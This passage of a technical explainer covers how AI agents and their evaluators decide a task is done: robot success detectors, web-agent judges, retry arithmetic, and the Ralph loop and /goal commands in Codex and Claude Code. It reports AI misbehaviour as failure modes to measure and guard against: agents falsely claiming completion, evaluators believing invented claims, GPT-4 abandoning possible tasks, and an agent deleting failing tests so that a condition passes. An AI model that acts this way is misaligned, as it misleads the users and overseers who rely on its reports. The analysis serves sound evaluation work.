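This gives thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three rows. A progress score also needs a cutoff. On Lee and colleagues' scale, accepting a 4 lets the robot stop with a minor requirement unmet, while requiring a 5 makes it repeat more work.

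The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 80% of attempts scored at 0.8 succeeded. A new camera position can make them inaccurate. Du and colleagues' purpose-built gear detectors used a threshold of 0.5, and one fell from 99.1% to 50.9% when the camera changed. A different threshold might have recovered some of the loss if all the scores had shifted in the same direction, but no threshold could help if the scores no longer separated successes from failures.

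Measurement error also affects the choice of limit. In Huang and colleagues' block-stacking experiment, the detector accepted a block if its measured position was within 3 centimetres of the target. The blocks were only 4 centimetres wide, so one that was really 3 centimetres off-centre would topple. Huang and colleagues still found this limit more reliable than a tighter one, which would have rejected properly stacked blocks because the vision system often misjudged where a block's centre was.

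Repeating a step doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. If a jar hides the cup from the camera, the robot may put the cup back in the same place, get the same low score and repeat this until it runs out of time or attempts. Looking from another angle or asking a person may be quicker. When p is 0.5 and either error wastes a minute, both choices lose half a minute on average, so a ten-second look that settles the matter is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of their system that can ask a person. In one example dialogue, the robot asks whether it has picked up a Snickers bar, which may be too thin for its gripper.

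## Web and computer-use agents judged from screenshots

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. It may have little more than screenshots to judge whether an action worked, and a decisive detail may have left the screen several steps earlier. But a program can sometimes check the result directly by reading the computer's files and databases.

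### Ending with an answer or with "impossible"

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, and 812 tasks to do on them. An agent ends its run with a "stop" action, which can include a text answer. If the task is to answer a question, such as which customer has cancelled the most orders, a program compares the answer with a stored one. If the task is to change something, such as by posting a question on the forum, the program finds the new post and checks its location and content.

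Some of the tasks are impossible. One asks for the shop's phone number, which the website doesn't give, so the correct answer is "N/A". In the first experiments, the instructions told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without that instruction.

| GPT-4's instructions | Impossible tasks recognised | Possible tasks completed | Overall score |
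|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 77.8% | 8.6% | 11.7% |
| Without the hint | 44.4% | 13.0% | 14.4% |

These percentages imply 36 impossible tasks and 776 possible ones, so with the hint GPT-4 got 12 more of the impossible tasks right and 34 fewer of the possible ones. Permission to stop made coding agents cheat less on contradictory tests, but here it also led GPT-4 to give up on tasks it could have done. GPT-4 is an old model, and a stronger agent would probably give up less often.

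*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 369 tasks on a real desktop operating system running in a virtual machine. A run ends when the agent chooses DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that the software has dropped or never had. Choosing FAIL earns full credit on those tasks and no credit on the others.

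An agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would therefore score 8.1%. In the original tests, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored less than that, and the best scored 12.2%. Low overall scores on such a benchmark are hard to interpret without separate scores for possible and impossible tasks, which Zhou and colleagues reported.

### Hand-written checks and live websites

OSWorld's checks inspect the machine after the run, for example by testing whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a spreadsheet contains the right values. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 functions for this, and developing and testing the check for one task took about two hours. People completed the tasks in a median of just under two minutes. Two hours of work per check is reasonable for a benchmark that many researchers will reuse, but not for a request that a user makes once.

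Tasks on live websites are even harder to judge because the sites change. A redesign can break a check that looks for a particular web address or button, and the correct answer to "find the cheapest flight on Friday" may change within the hour. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection released in 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. *OSUniverse* (2025) criticises OSWorld for relying on fixed checks of live sites, which makes some of its scores unreliable. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's copies of websites because product lists and review counts on real sites change too often.

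An outside developer can't query a real shop's database to see whether an order exists, so even a check that never went out of date would have to rely mostly on what the agent saw and did.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, an evaluator that works from this record, to score agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Suppose a user asks an agent to reserve the cheapest hotel in Porto for 5 June that has free cancellation and a rating of at least 8. WebJudge would work as follows:

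1. A language model reads the request and lists its requirements: Porto, 5 June, free cancellation, a rating of 8 or more, the lowest price, and a completed reservation.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. A page with the free-cancellation filter switched on might get a 5 and a cookie notice a 1. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model compares the requirements with the selected screenshots and the list of actions. It might find every filter in place but no page confirming the reservation.
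4. It returns "success" or "failure". Every listed requirement is supposed to be necessary, so the missing reservation should produce a "failure".

In practice, one call to the model covers the last two steps.

WebJudge's second step is its main difference from earlier evaluators. The evaluator in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the final screenshot, which could show the hotel reservation without the cancellation terms. The WebVoyager benchmark's evaluator uses all the screenshots, and a long run can have more than 100. WebJudge also ignores the agent's closing message, because Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in these messages often misled WebVoyager's evaluator.

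At least two people labelled each run of six agents. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with them.

| Evaluator | Using GPT-4o | Using o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Pan and colleagues' evaluator | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | 73.9% | 78.7% |

A version of WebJudge that uses a small trained model to select the screenshots reached 87.0%. It is also cheaper because it needs only two calls to a large model per run, instead of at least one per screenshot.

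Even an evaluator that always answered "failure" would have agreed with the human labels 61% of the time, because the six agents succeeded in 39% of runs on average. An agreement rate of 85.7% means about one verdict in seven is wrong, and it doesn't show whether the errors are accepted failures or rejected successes.

### Rules that are too strict and models that are too lenient

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured the two kinds of error separately. It compared expert labels for 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, including WebArena, with the verdicts of 12 model-based evaluators and of the benchmarks' own rules. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepted.

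| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with the final page as structured text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Pan and colleagues' evaluator, with the final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav, which reads a summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 evaluators reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The rules accepted fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successes. In one WebArena task, the rule rejected an agent's correct answer because it was a full sentence instead of exactly "Acadia National Park".

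This strictness can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that an agent using GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and one using Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%. An environment check is therefore not necessarily a better reference than a model's judgment, even when it looks more objective.

The evaluators often repeated the agents' mistakes. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped without buying it, but the evaluator wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent opened the second item in the first row when the user wanted the one in the second row. The agent wrote that this was the right item, and an evaluator without access to the screenshots accepted the claim.

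Listing the requirements first, as WebJudge does, should make it harder to overlook a word like "buy". Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same collection of runs and got 82.0% precision, close to that of the rules, but they describe this version as overly conservative, with relatively low recall. More material doesn't always help an evaluator. When Lù and colleagues added the page's structured text to the final screenshot, GPT-4o mini's precision fell from 64.5% to 62.1%.

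### Newer evaluators and their error rates

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, an evaluator for web tasks. It writes its list of requirements before seeing the run, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot against every requirement, so that a screenshot that matters for only one requirement is kept. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as a warranty the user didn't ask for.

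The Universal Verifier gives two verdicts, one on how well the agent worked and one on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks on the first and fail the second. Having two verdicts is useful for impossible tasks, where a single "failure" doesn't show whether the agent or the website was responsible.

Rosset and colleagues tested it on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own team labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled 106. Each cell in the table gives the share of failed runs that the evaluator accepted, then the share of successful runs that it rejected.

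| Evaluator | Team's labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, using GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32% | 8%, 31% |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge, using GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57% | 26%, 29% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator, using GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 60%, 12% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. The outside labels are the better test, because Rosset and colleagues used the other set while developing the system. The published figures for the outside labels imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded. Failures are so common that, even though the verifier accepts only 8% of them, they make up roughly a third of the runs it accepts.

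The human labels are uncertain too. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that experts in Lù and colleagues' study had labelled successful, and judged that eight had failed under their own stricter guidelines. In Rosset and colleagues' study, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The annotators may have noticed real mistakes or deferred to a confident explanation.

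All these evaluators judge a finished recording. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) instead inspects the machine after the agent has stopped. If the task was to save a note, a screenshot can show the text on the screen, but VeriCUA can also read the stored file. It checks the agent's claim of completion and never accepts that claim alone as proof that a requirement is met. If the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains.

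The next table compares VeriCUA with an evaluator that makes a single judgement from the run's observations. Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a rejection, so the third column includes successes on which VeriCUA abstained.

| Test environment | Failures accepted, single judgement | Failures accepted, VeriCUA | Successes rejected, VeriCUA | Runs without a decision, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
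| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 30% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of agents' false reports that they had finished. However, each benchmark's own check determined which reports counted as false, and Lù and colleagues' results suggest that such checks can be wrong.

VeriCUA's biggest advantage seems to come from its access to the machine. In a separate test where it had only recordings of WebArena runs, its accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for an evaluator that checks a list of requirements against sampled screenshots. A company could give such a tool access to its employees' computers but not to an airline's booking system, so the verdict on many web tasks still depends on screenshots.

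### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

Most of these evaluators were built to score agents or to choose examples for training. *Fara-1.5* (2026), for instance, admits a run to its training data only if it passes three evaluators, one of which checks for unnecessary steps. An evaluator's verdict can also help determine when an agent stops. Pan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and tries again. Their evaluator judged whether an attempt had failed, so the agent didn't need the benchmark's answers. This raised the best agent's success rate by up to 29%.

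More recent work has used a verdict to decide whether to accept a finished run. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an evaluator checked 229 finished retail runs by customer-service agents. It rejected 83 of the 137 bad runs (61%) and 16 of the 92 good ones (17%). The share of good runs rose from 40% before the check to 58% among accepted runs, but 54 bad runs still passed.

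Combining such a check with retries changes the odds again. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The evaluator accepts 85% of successes and 25% of failures. For a single attempt:

correct acceptance = 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34

false acceptance = 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

The evaluator rejects the remaining 51%, and the agent tries again. With no limit on attempts, the chance of ending with a correct acceptance is

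0.34 × (1 + 0.51 + 0.51² + …) = 0.34 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.69

and the chance of ending with a false one is 0.15 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.31.

| Attempts allowed | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Retrying doubles both the share of tasks that end in real success and the share that end in false success. About 69% of accepted runs are good however many attempts the harness allows, so retries don't make an acceptance more reliable. They turn failures the user would have known about into a mixture of good results and undetected bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected failure does.

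With a better evaluator, one that has the Universal Verifier's error rates on the outside labels, the same agent would end with a correct result 85% of the time and a falsely accepted one 15% of the time. It would need about three attempts on average instead of two. If the agent were weaker and succeeded in only 10% of attempts, 73% of the original evaluator's acceptances would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the agent's and the evaluator's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. But an agent that misunderstands a request will often misunderstand it again, and an evaluator that overlooks the word "buy" once may do so every time. The next table shows what unlimited retries would produce if errors on a given task recurred on every attempt. The results of a single attempt are the same in every row.

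| What repeats on a given task | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Never accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| The agent's success or failure | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| The evaluator's errors | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Both | 34% | 15% | 51% |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent can do 40% of the tasks and never the other 60%, so each retry on that 60% only gives the evaluator another chance to accept a failure. If the evaluator's errors repeat across retries but the agent's results don't, retrying is fairly safe, because an evaluator that correctly rejects one failure will keep rejecting failures on that task until the agent succeeds. When both repeat, retrying achieves nothing, and on half the tasks the agent continues until its budget runs out.

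Real systems fall somewhere between these rows. Since agents find some tasks much harder than others, the second row is probably a better warning than the first. A developer could estimate where a system falls by running the same tasks several times and having people check the results. If the evaluator also explains why it rejected the work, the agent may do better on its next attempt, but a mistaken explanation can lead it to undo something that was right.

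On a live website, each attempt also directly affects later ones. Researchers can reset WebArena to its starting state, but a hotel reservation stays in place between attempts. In the original example, the evaluator rejects a real success in 6% of attempts, and with unlimited retries this happens at least once on about 11% of tasks. If the task is to reserve a room, the agent could then reserve a second one when it retries. Before retrying, the harness should have the agent look for an existing reservation and let it end the run if it finds one.

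## Coding tools that run until a stated goal is met: the Ralph loop, Codex and Claude Code

The simplest remedy for a coding agent that stops too early is to start it again. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, made this automatic in July 2025 with the Ralph Wiggum loop, which takes its name from a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in his *bio*, calls it a brute-force technique that feeds errors back into simple prompts until working software comes out. The whole program fits on one line, which the community site Awesome Claude gives as:

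```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude ; done
```

The command shell passes the contents of PROMPT.md to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, waits for it to finish, and repeats. Each round starts a new agent with the same prompt and no earlier conversation, so it can find previous work only in the project's files and their saved history.

This loop has no rule for stopping. When one agent writes its closing message, the loop starts another, so a person has to watch and interrupt it. This keeps the work from ending too early, but the loop also continues after the task is done. Suppose the prompt is to repair the date filter on the invoice page. If the first agent makes the midnight mistake, the second may notice it when it reads the code afresh. But if the third gets the filter right, the loop still starts a fourth with the same instructions, and that agent may tidy or break code that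 was fine.

### A phrase that ends the loop

Anthropic offers a plugin version with two stop rules. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page lists 196,527 installs. The user supplies a prompt, a maximum number of rounds and a "completion promise", which is a phrase such as DONE. The plugin keeps all three in a small file with a count of the rounds so far, according to *The Ralph Wiggum Plugin*. It relies on a stop hook, a piece of code that Claude Code runs whenever the model is about to end its turn and that can refuse to let it. The run then goes like this:

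1. Claude works on the prompt until it tries to stop.
2. The hook looks for the phrase in what Claude has written.
3. If the phrase is missing and rounds remain, the hook blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again.
4. If Claude has written the phrase, or the count has reached the maximum, the hook lets the session end.

The phrase makes the claim of completion explicit. Without the plugin, any message that contains no tool call ends the turn, so an agent can stop by accident when reporting progress. The plugin requires the agent to write DONE, which prevents these accidental stops but not false claims of success, because the hook only compares strings and doesn't check the program.

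The agent also has no phrase for giving up. The plugin's documentation, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, warns that exact string matching rules out separate phrases for "SUCCESS" and "BLOCKED", and recommends a maximum number of rounds as the primary safety mechanism. An agent with an impossible task can therefore keep trying until the rounds run out, or write DONE anyway. Coding agents took fewer shortcuts on contradictory tests when they could stop and ask for a person, so having no way to give up may make false claims of completion more likely.

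The plugin also repeats the prompt within one continuing session, whereas Huntley's loop starts a new one each time. The makers of wiggum.sh, who are promoting a rival tool, object that by round 20 the plugin's model is rereading the full history of its attempts. The difference could matter for judging completion, because a new agent has to inspect the files to learn their state, while an agent in a long session can rely on its own earlier statements.

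### Two commands called /goal

OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex on 30 April 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) described it as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Claude Code gained a command of the same name in the week of 11–15 May (Anthropic, *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, 2026). The Codex command left experimental status on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026).

Both commands take a condition in ordinary language. This text serves as both the first instruction and the completion criterion, as OpenAI's *Prompting* guide explains for Codex. When a turn ends, the harness can start another without waiting for the user. The two tools differ in what decides that no further turn is needed.

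In Codex, the working model decides whether the goal is met. The harness stores the goal with a status, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the model may mark it complete only when the evidence supports this. The user or the system controls pausing, resuming, clearing and budget stops. An independent reading of the source code, posted on the developer site CSDN, reproduces the tool that the model calls to change the status. The tool accepts two values, "complete" and "blocked", and the model may choose "blocked" only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns. If the goal is still active at the end of a turn, the harness sends the model a hidden message that repeats the goal and asks for an audit before the model claims completion.

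In Claude Code, a second model decides. After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which is Anthropic's Haiku by default. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* lists three possible verdicts, each with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and Claude takes the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved. "Impossible" also clears the goal but records a failure. (In its report on the launch, VentureBeat described only two verdicts, done and not done.)

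### One goal through both tools

Anthropic's documentation uses the goal "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". The test/auth folder would contain tests for something like a login system. A lint step runs a program, called a linter, that checks code for style errors and likely mistakes without executing it. Suppose three of 40 tests fail at the start and the linter gives two warnings.

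Claude Code starts a turn with the condition as its instruction. Claude runs the tests, repairs the login code, runs the tests again and reports that all 40 pass. The evaluator finds no lint result in the conversation and returns "not yet met" with that reason. In the second turn, Claude runs the linter and gets two warnings. It fixes both, one by deleting an import that appears to be unused, and runs the linter again. The conversation now contains a passing test run and a clean lint run, so the evaluator will probably return "met".

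But Claude last ran the tests before it deleted the import. If a test depended on that import, the condition no longer holds, even though the conversation contains successful output for both of its parts. A careful evaluator, which cannot run the tests itself, would notice the order and ask for another run.

Codex might do the same work in the first turn and end with a message that the tests pass. Since the goal is still active, the harness starts a second turn, in which Codex clears the lint warnings. Before it marks the goal complete, Codex is supposed to check each requirement against the current files and command output, which here means rerunning the tests. If it does, it finds the broken import and repairs it. But the harness doesn't force that second test run, and Codex may skip it because its context already shows 40 passing tests.

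Other things can happen along the way:

| Event | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| A turn makes no tool call | The harness holds back the next automatic turn; the goal stays active | After several such turns in a row, the harness warns the user and stops; the goal stays set |
| Background work is still running | The harness waits until the session is idle | The harness skips the evaluation for that turn |
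| The budget ends | The harness marks the goal "budget-limited" and asks for a summary | The evaluator judges any limit that the user wrote into the condition |
| The work is stuck | The working model may mark the goal "blocked" after three turns | The evaluator may return "impossible" |
| The user steps in | Pause, resume, edit or clear | Clear or replace |

A turn without a tool call usually means that the model has only talked, for example by announcing that it will run the linter next. To avoid paying for a series of such turns, Codex stops after one and Claude Code after several. Either tool may therefore stop too early, when the model would have started work in the next turn. In Codex, the goal stays active after the stop, so a user who comes back later may find that nobody is working on it. The post on CSDN reports finding Codex's rule in a source code comment but no separate field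 that implements it, so the exact behaviour may differ from OpenAI's description.

If Claude ends its turn while background work is still running, such as a 40-minute test run, an evaluator would see the command but no result. Claude Code therefore postpones the evaluation and delivers the output to Claude as a new turn when the tests finish. After 30 minutes, it also sends a check-in that lists the running tasks, with a request to read their output and fix or stop any that are stuck. If the tests have frozen, the next check-in comes an hour later and further ones follow every two hours. When nothing else is happening in the session, Claude Code starts at most three such check-ins before waiting for the user, so a frozen test can't keep restarting the model indefinitely.

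### When the budget ends or the work is stuck

In Codex, the user can set a token budget for the goal. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by them. The harness counts output tokens and any input tokens not cached from earlier calls. It updates the count when a tool finishes and when a turn ends, so a run can exceed its budget. With a budget of 200,000 tokens, a step that takes the count from 190,000 to 205,000 finishes before the harness reacts. In 60ke's small Python imitation of the system, described in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a run with a budget of 5,000 tokens ended at 5,600.

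When the token budget runs out, the harness marks the goal "budget-limited" and prompts the model to start nothing new, summarize its progress and name the next step. Shi stresses in *Codex Source Dive (II)* that running out of budget doesn't make the goal complete. The prompt doesn't allow the model to mark it complete for that reason alone, though the model may do so if its last repair finished the job. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* that each continuation prompt includes the time elapsed and the tokens remaining, so the model can choose to wrap up before the limit.

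Claude Code handles limits less strictly. Anthropic suggests adding a clause to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator, which is also a model and can make mistakes, judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. The condition "all tests pass, or stop after 20 turns" is satisfied after 20 turns however many tests fail, so an evaluator that takes it literally should return "met", and Claude Code would then record the goal as achieved. The evaluator's reason would presumably mention the turn limit, but a user who looks only at the status could think the tests passed when the run had only reached its limit. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify which verdict the evaluator should return in this case.

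Errors can end a run too. If the account runs out of credit or the login fails, Claude Code clears the goal and shows a warning with the cause. After a temporary error, such as an overloaded server, it leaves the goal active.

Codex and Claude Code also have different rules for stopping when the agent can't make progress. Suppose the tests need a database password that the agent doesn't have. Codex may report itself blocked once it has met this obstacle in three consecutive turns, because it can't proceed without the user's input. In Claude Code, "impossible" means that the condition can never be satisfied, which isn't true of a missing password. The evaluator may therefore keep returning "not yet met" while Claude replies each time that it is waiting. After several turns without a tool call, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the user.

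Anthropic describes no waiting period before the evaluator may return "impossible". The evaluator, a small model, could agree with a pessimistic message from Claude after one turn and end the run while there was still something to try. The three-turn rule in Codex guards against this but can waste up to two turns. The rule is also only an instruction to the model, which has to decide whether the current obstacle is the same as the earlier one.

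### What the transcript leaves out

Anthropic's evaluator has a clear advantage over the hook in the Ralph plugin because it reads the conversation, including the output of the commands Claude ran. If three tests failed, that output shows the failures whatever Claude writes afterwards. Nous Research's agent Hermes gives its judge less evidence, so the judge comes close to assessing only whether the agent sounds finished. The judge is a light model that checks the goal against the assistant's last response, according to the company's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*.

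The Claude Code evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only from what Claude has brought into the conversation. Anthropic says so and advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. Test results fit that advice well. Another of the documentation's examples, "CHANGELOG.md has an entry for every PR merged this week", fits it less well. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) Suppose the team merged 12 PRs but Claude's search found only 11, perhaps because it got the first day of the week wrong. Claude adds 11 entries and shows the list. The evaluator can only compare those entries with the 11 PRs Claude found, so it can't detect that one is missing.

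Claude can also meet a condition in a way the user didn't want. If it deletes the three failing tests, all 37 remaining tests in test/auth pass. Anthropic recommends stating what must not change, for example that no other test file is modified. The evaluator can then check for such edits, but only if they are visible in the conversation. If Claude runs a script that rewrites several files and prints only "finished", the conversation may not show which files changed. Evidence can also be lost in a long session when Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation to save space, since the summary may keep "all tests passed" but drop the test output.

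The evaluator also gives a verdict after every turn, except those with background work, whether or not Claude has claimed to be finished. Most of these verdicts should be easy, as when the conversation ends with three failing tests. But a long run gives the evaluator many chances to accept by mistake, as with a robot that keeps querying its success detector. Even if the evaluator wrongly accepted only 3% of unfinished turns (an invented figure), and its errors were independent, it would stop a goal that needs 20 turns of work too early about 46% of the time.

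### A worker that audits itself

The Codex worker has the tools that Anthropic's evaluator lacks. It can rerun the tests after the last edit, list the merged changes again and open the files. The hidden message tells it to treat completion as unproven and to proceed roughly as follows:

1. Derive concrete requirements from the goal and from any files or plans it refers to, without shrinking the original scope.
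2. For each requirement, identify the evidence that would prove it, such as a file, the output of a command or the behaviour of the running program.
3. Inspect that evidence as it is now.
4. Decide whether it proves the requirement, contradicts it, shows unfinished work, is too weak, or is missing.
5. Keep working unless every requirement has proof.

The message also warns against using a narrow check to support a broad claim: "The audit must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work." As written, this standard is stricter than the one most evaluators in earlier sections apply, and it directly addresses the problem of the stale test run.

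Codex still checks its own work. If it has misunderstood the goal, it will derive the wrong requirements and find good evidence that it has met them. With the date filter, it might list "invoices from 31 March appear", test only an invoice stamped at midnight and mark the requirement as proved. A separate model may also misread the goal, but it hasn't already been working from Codex's misreading.

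The harness can't verify that the audit took place, because the tool that marks a goal complete takes only a status as its argument and has no field for evidence. Willison noticed at the release that OpenAI had built the feature mainly from two prompts, one for continuing and one for the budget limit. OpenAI's pages describe the standard for completion in two ways. *Using Goals in Codex* says that a goal isn't complete just because the model believes it is probably done. But *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", and the audit is meant to give that confidence a basis.

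During a long run, Codex may condense its conversation history. The goal is not lost, because the harness stores it outside the conversation and can insert it again afterward. The audit instructions arrive with each automatic turn, so if Codex condenses the conversation in the middle of a very long turn, the summary may omit them. The model would then decide whether the goal is met using only the shorter rules in the tool's description.

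Codex can also write the goal itself. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the security firm's engineers rarely type the command and prefer to have Codex set the goal through a tool call. One model may then draft the criterion, do the work and judge the result, with no outside check unless somebody reads the draft. A well-chosen criterion reduces the risk of a wrong verdict. In one of the firm's examples, Codex had to turn known vulnerabilities into search rules that flag the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. A rule that flags everything or nothing fails this test, so even a careless audit is less likely to accept a bad rule.

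Self-audit looks most useful when no single command can show whether the goal has been met. OpenAI describes giving Codex the goal of reproducing a finance paper, *Deep Hedging*, as far as the available material allowed, and reporting what was reproduced, approximated or blocked. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and trained new versions of the paper's trading strategies. It could not reproduce the original strategies exactly, because the paper doesn't provide the random seeds or the trained models. The result was a partial reproduction with the gaps labelled. Checking that report's accuracy requires opening the files and rerunning calculations, which a model limited to the transcript can't do. But this is OpenAI's own demonstration, and it doesn't show how often Codex succeeds at such goals.

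### Which judge makes fewer mistakes

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs the same tasks through both commands and counts the errors. Neither company's documentation gives a rate of false success or premature stopping for its own design. VentureBeat quotes Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr as saying, "The model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done", but he gave no figures. He may well be right about a model that only rereads its own work, but the worker in Codex can check things that the evaluator in Claude Code can't.

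Evidence from other settings is mixed. Advani's transcript-reading evaluators and the coding monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested both made many mistakes, but they had to judge harder questions than whether a test command printed a failure. VeriCUA's results support using a judge with access to the machine, but that judge was also separate from the worker. By default, neither `/goal` command uses a judge that is both separate from the worker and able to access the machine.

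A fair test would keep the working model and the tasks fixed and change only how the system judges whether the work is finished. The judge could be the working model without an audit, the working model with one, a second model that reads the transcript, or a second model with tools. Researchers could then use hidden tests to measure how often each arrangement stopped on unfinished work, and trajectories to measure how long each continued after the work was done. Comparing the Codex and Claude Code products directly would not isolate the effect of the judge, because they also differ in other ways, including their models.

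All four would probably miss some mistakes. Another of OpenAI's example goals is to get 95% of a web shop's checkout requests to finish in under 120 milliseconds. Suppose the true figure is 123 milliseconds, and benchmark results vary around it with a standard deviation of 3. Each run then has about a 16% chance of passing, so an agent that reruns the benchmark after each small, useless change has a 58% chance of at least one pass in five runs. It would stop at the first pass with real evidence in the transcript, and neither an auditor nor an evaluator would object unless it checked the earlier runs and identified the pass as possible luck. OpenAI does advise users to state in the goal how Codex should treat an unreliable benchmark.

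For a goal such as the one about test/auth, Claude Code users can replace either kind of judge with a script. The `/goal` command is itself a stop hook that calls a model, and users can instead write a stop hook that runs the tests and the linter whenever Claude tries to finish, and blocks the exit unless both succeed. This removes the problem of the deleted import, since the tests always run after the last edit, but the tests can still be too weak and Claude may still be able to change them. The hook also takes more effort to set up than typing a sentence. And because it applies to every session covered by the settings file, it would run the login tests even when the user had only asked Claude to explain a function.

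## Vague requests: deciding what counts as done

The instruction "Reproduce this paper" doesn't specify when an agent should stop. It could mean redrawing one chart, getting similar numbers from new data, or rerunning the original programs and getting identical output. The `/goal` loops in Codex and Claude Code keep an agent working until it appears to meet a criterion, but someone has to write that criterion first.

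### From "reproduce the paper" to a list of claims

OpenAI's partial reproduction was of *Deep Hedging*, a paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood on whether neural networks can learn to hedge (trade to offset possible losses) as effectively as strategies derived from a mathematical model of the market. OpenAI's example of a weak goal is "Reproduce" followed by the paper's title. This doesn't specify which results matter, whether a close match counts, or what to do about missing material. An agent could redraw one chart and claim success, or use its whole budget trying to recover trained networks that the paper doesn't provide.

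The stronger goal tells Codex to attempt every headline result, verify the outputs and write a report that separates four kinds of finding:

| Finding | Example from OpenAI's run |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Codex recalculated a reference price from the paper |
| Approximate | A newly trained strategy came close to the published hedge |
| Blocked | Codex could not replay the original training exactly |
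| Uncertain | The original training data and networks are unavailable for comparison |

For each claim, the report can list how Codex tested it, the evidence, the resulting status and any remaining doubt. The run is complete once Codex has tried to reproduce every headline claim and given each one a status that the evidence supports. Codex can therefore finish honestly even though an exact reproduction is impossible.

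The stronger goal still doesn't define when a reproduction counts as the "strongest", and more training might always bring the numbers a little closer. It also doesn't define how close an approximate result has to be. A user could add a tolerance, such as 1% of the published price, and a limit on training runs per claim.

### Six parts of a goal

OpenAI recommends that a goal define six things. The table applies them to the broken date filter on the invoice page, with invented examples of what could go wrong if the user left each one out.

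| Part | For the date filter | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: what should be true at the end | The page shows every invoice in the chosen range, including both end dates | The agent decides that the range excludes the last day |
| Verification surface: the evidence that proves it | Trial invoices from the start, middle and end of 31 March | The agent rereads its change and assumes that it works |
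| Constraints: what must not get worse | The printed report and existing tests still work | The repair breaks the printed report |
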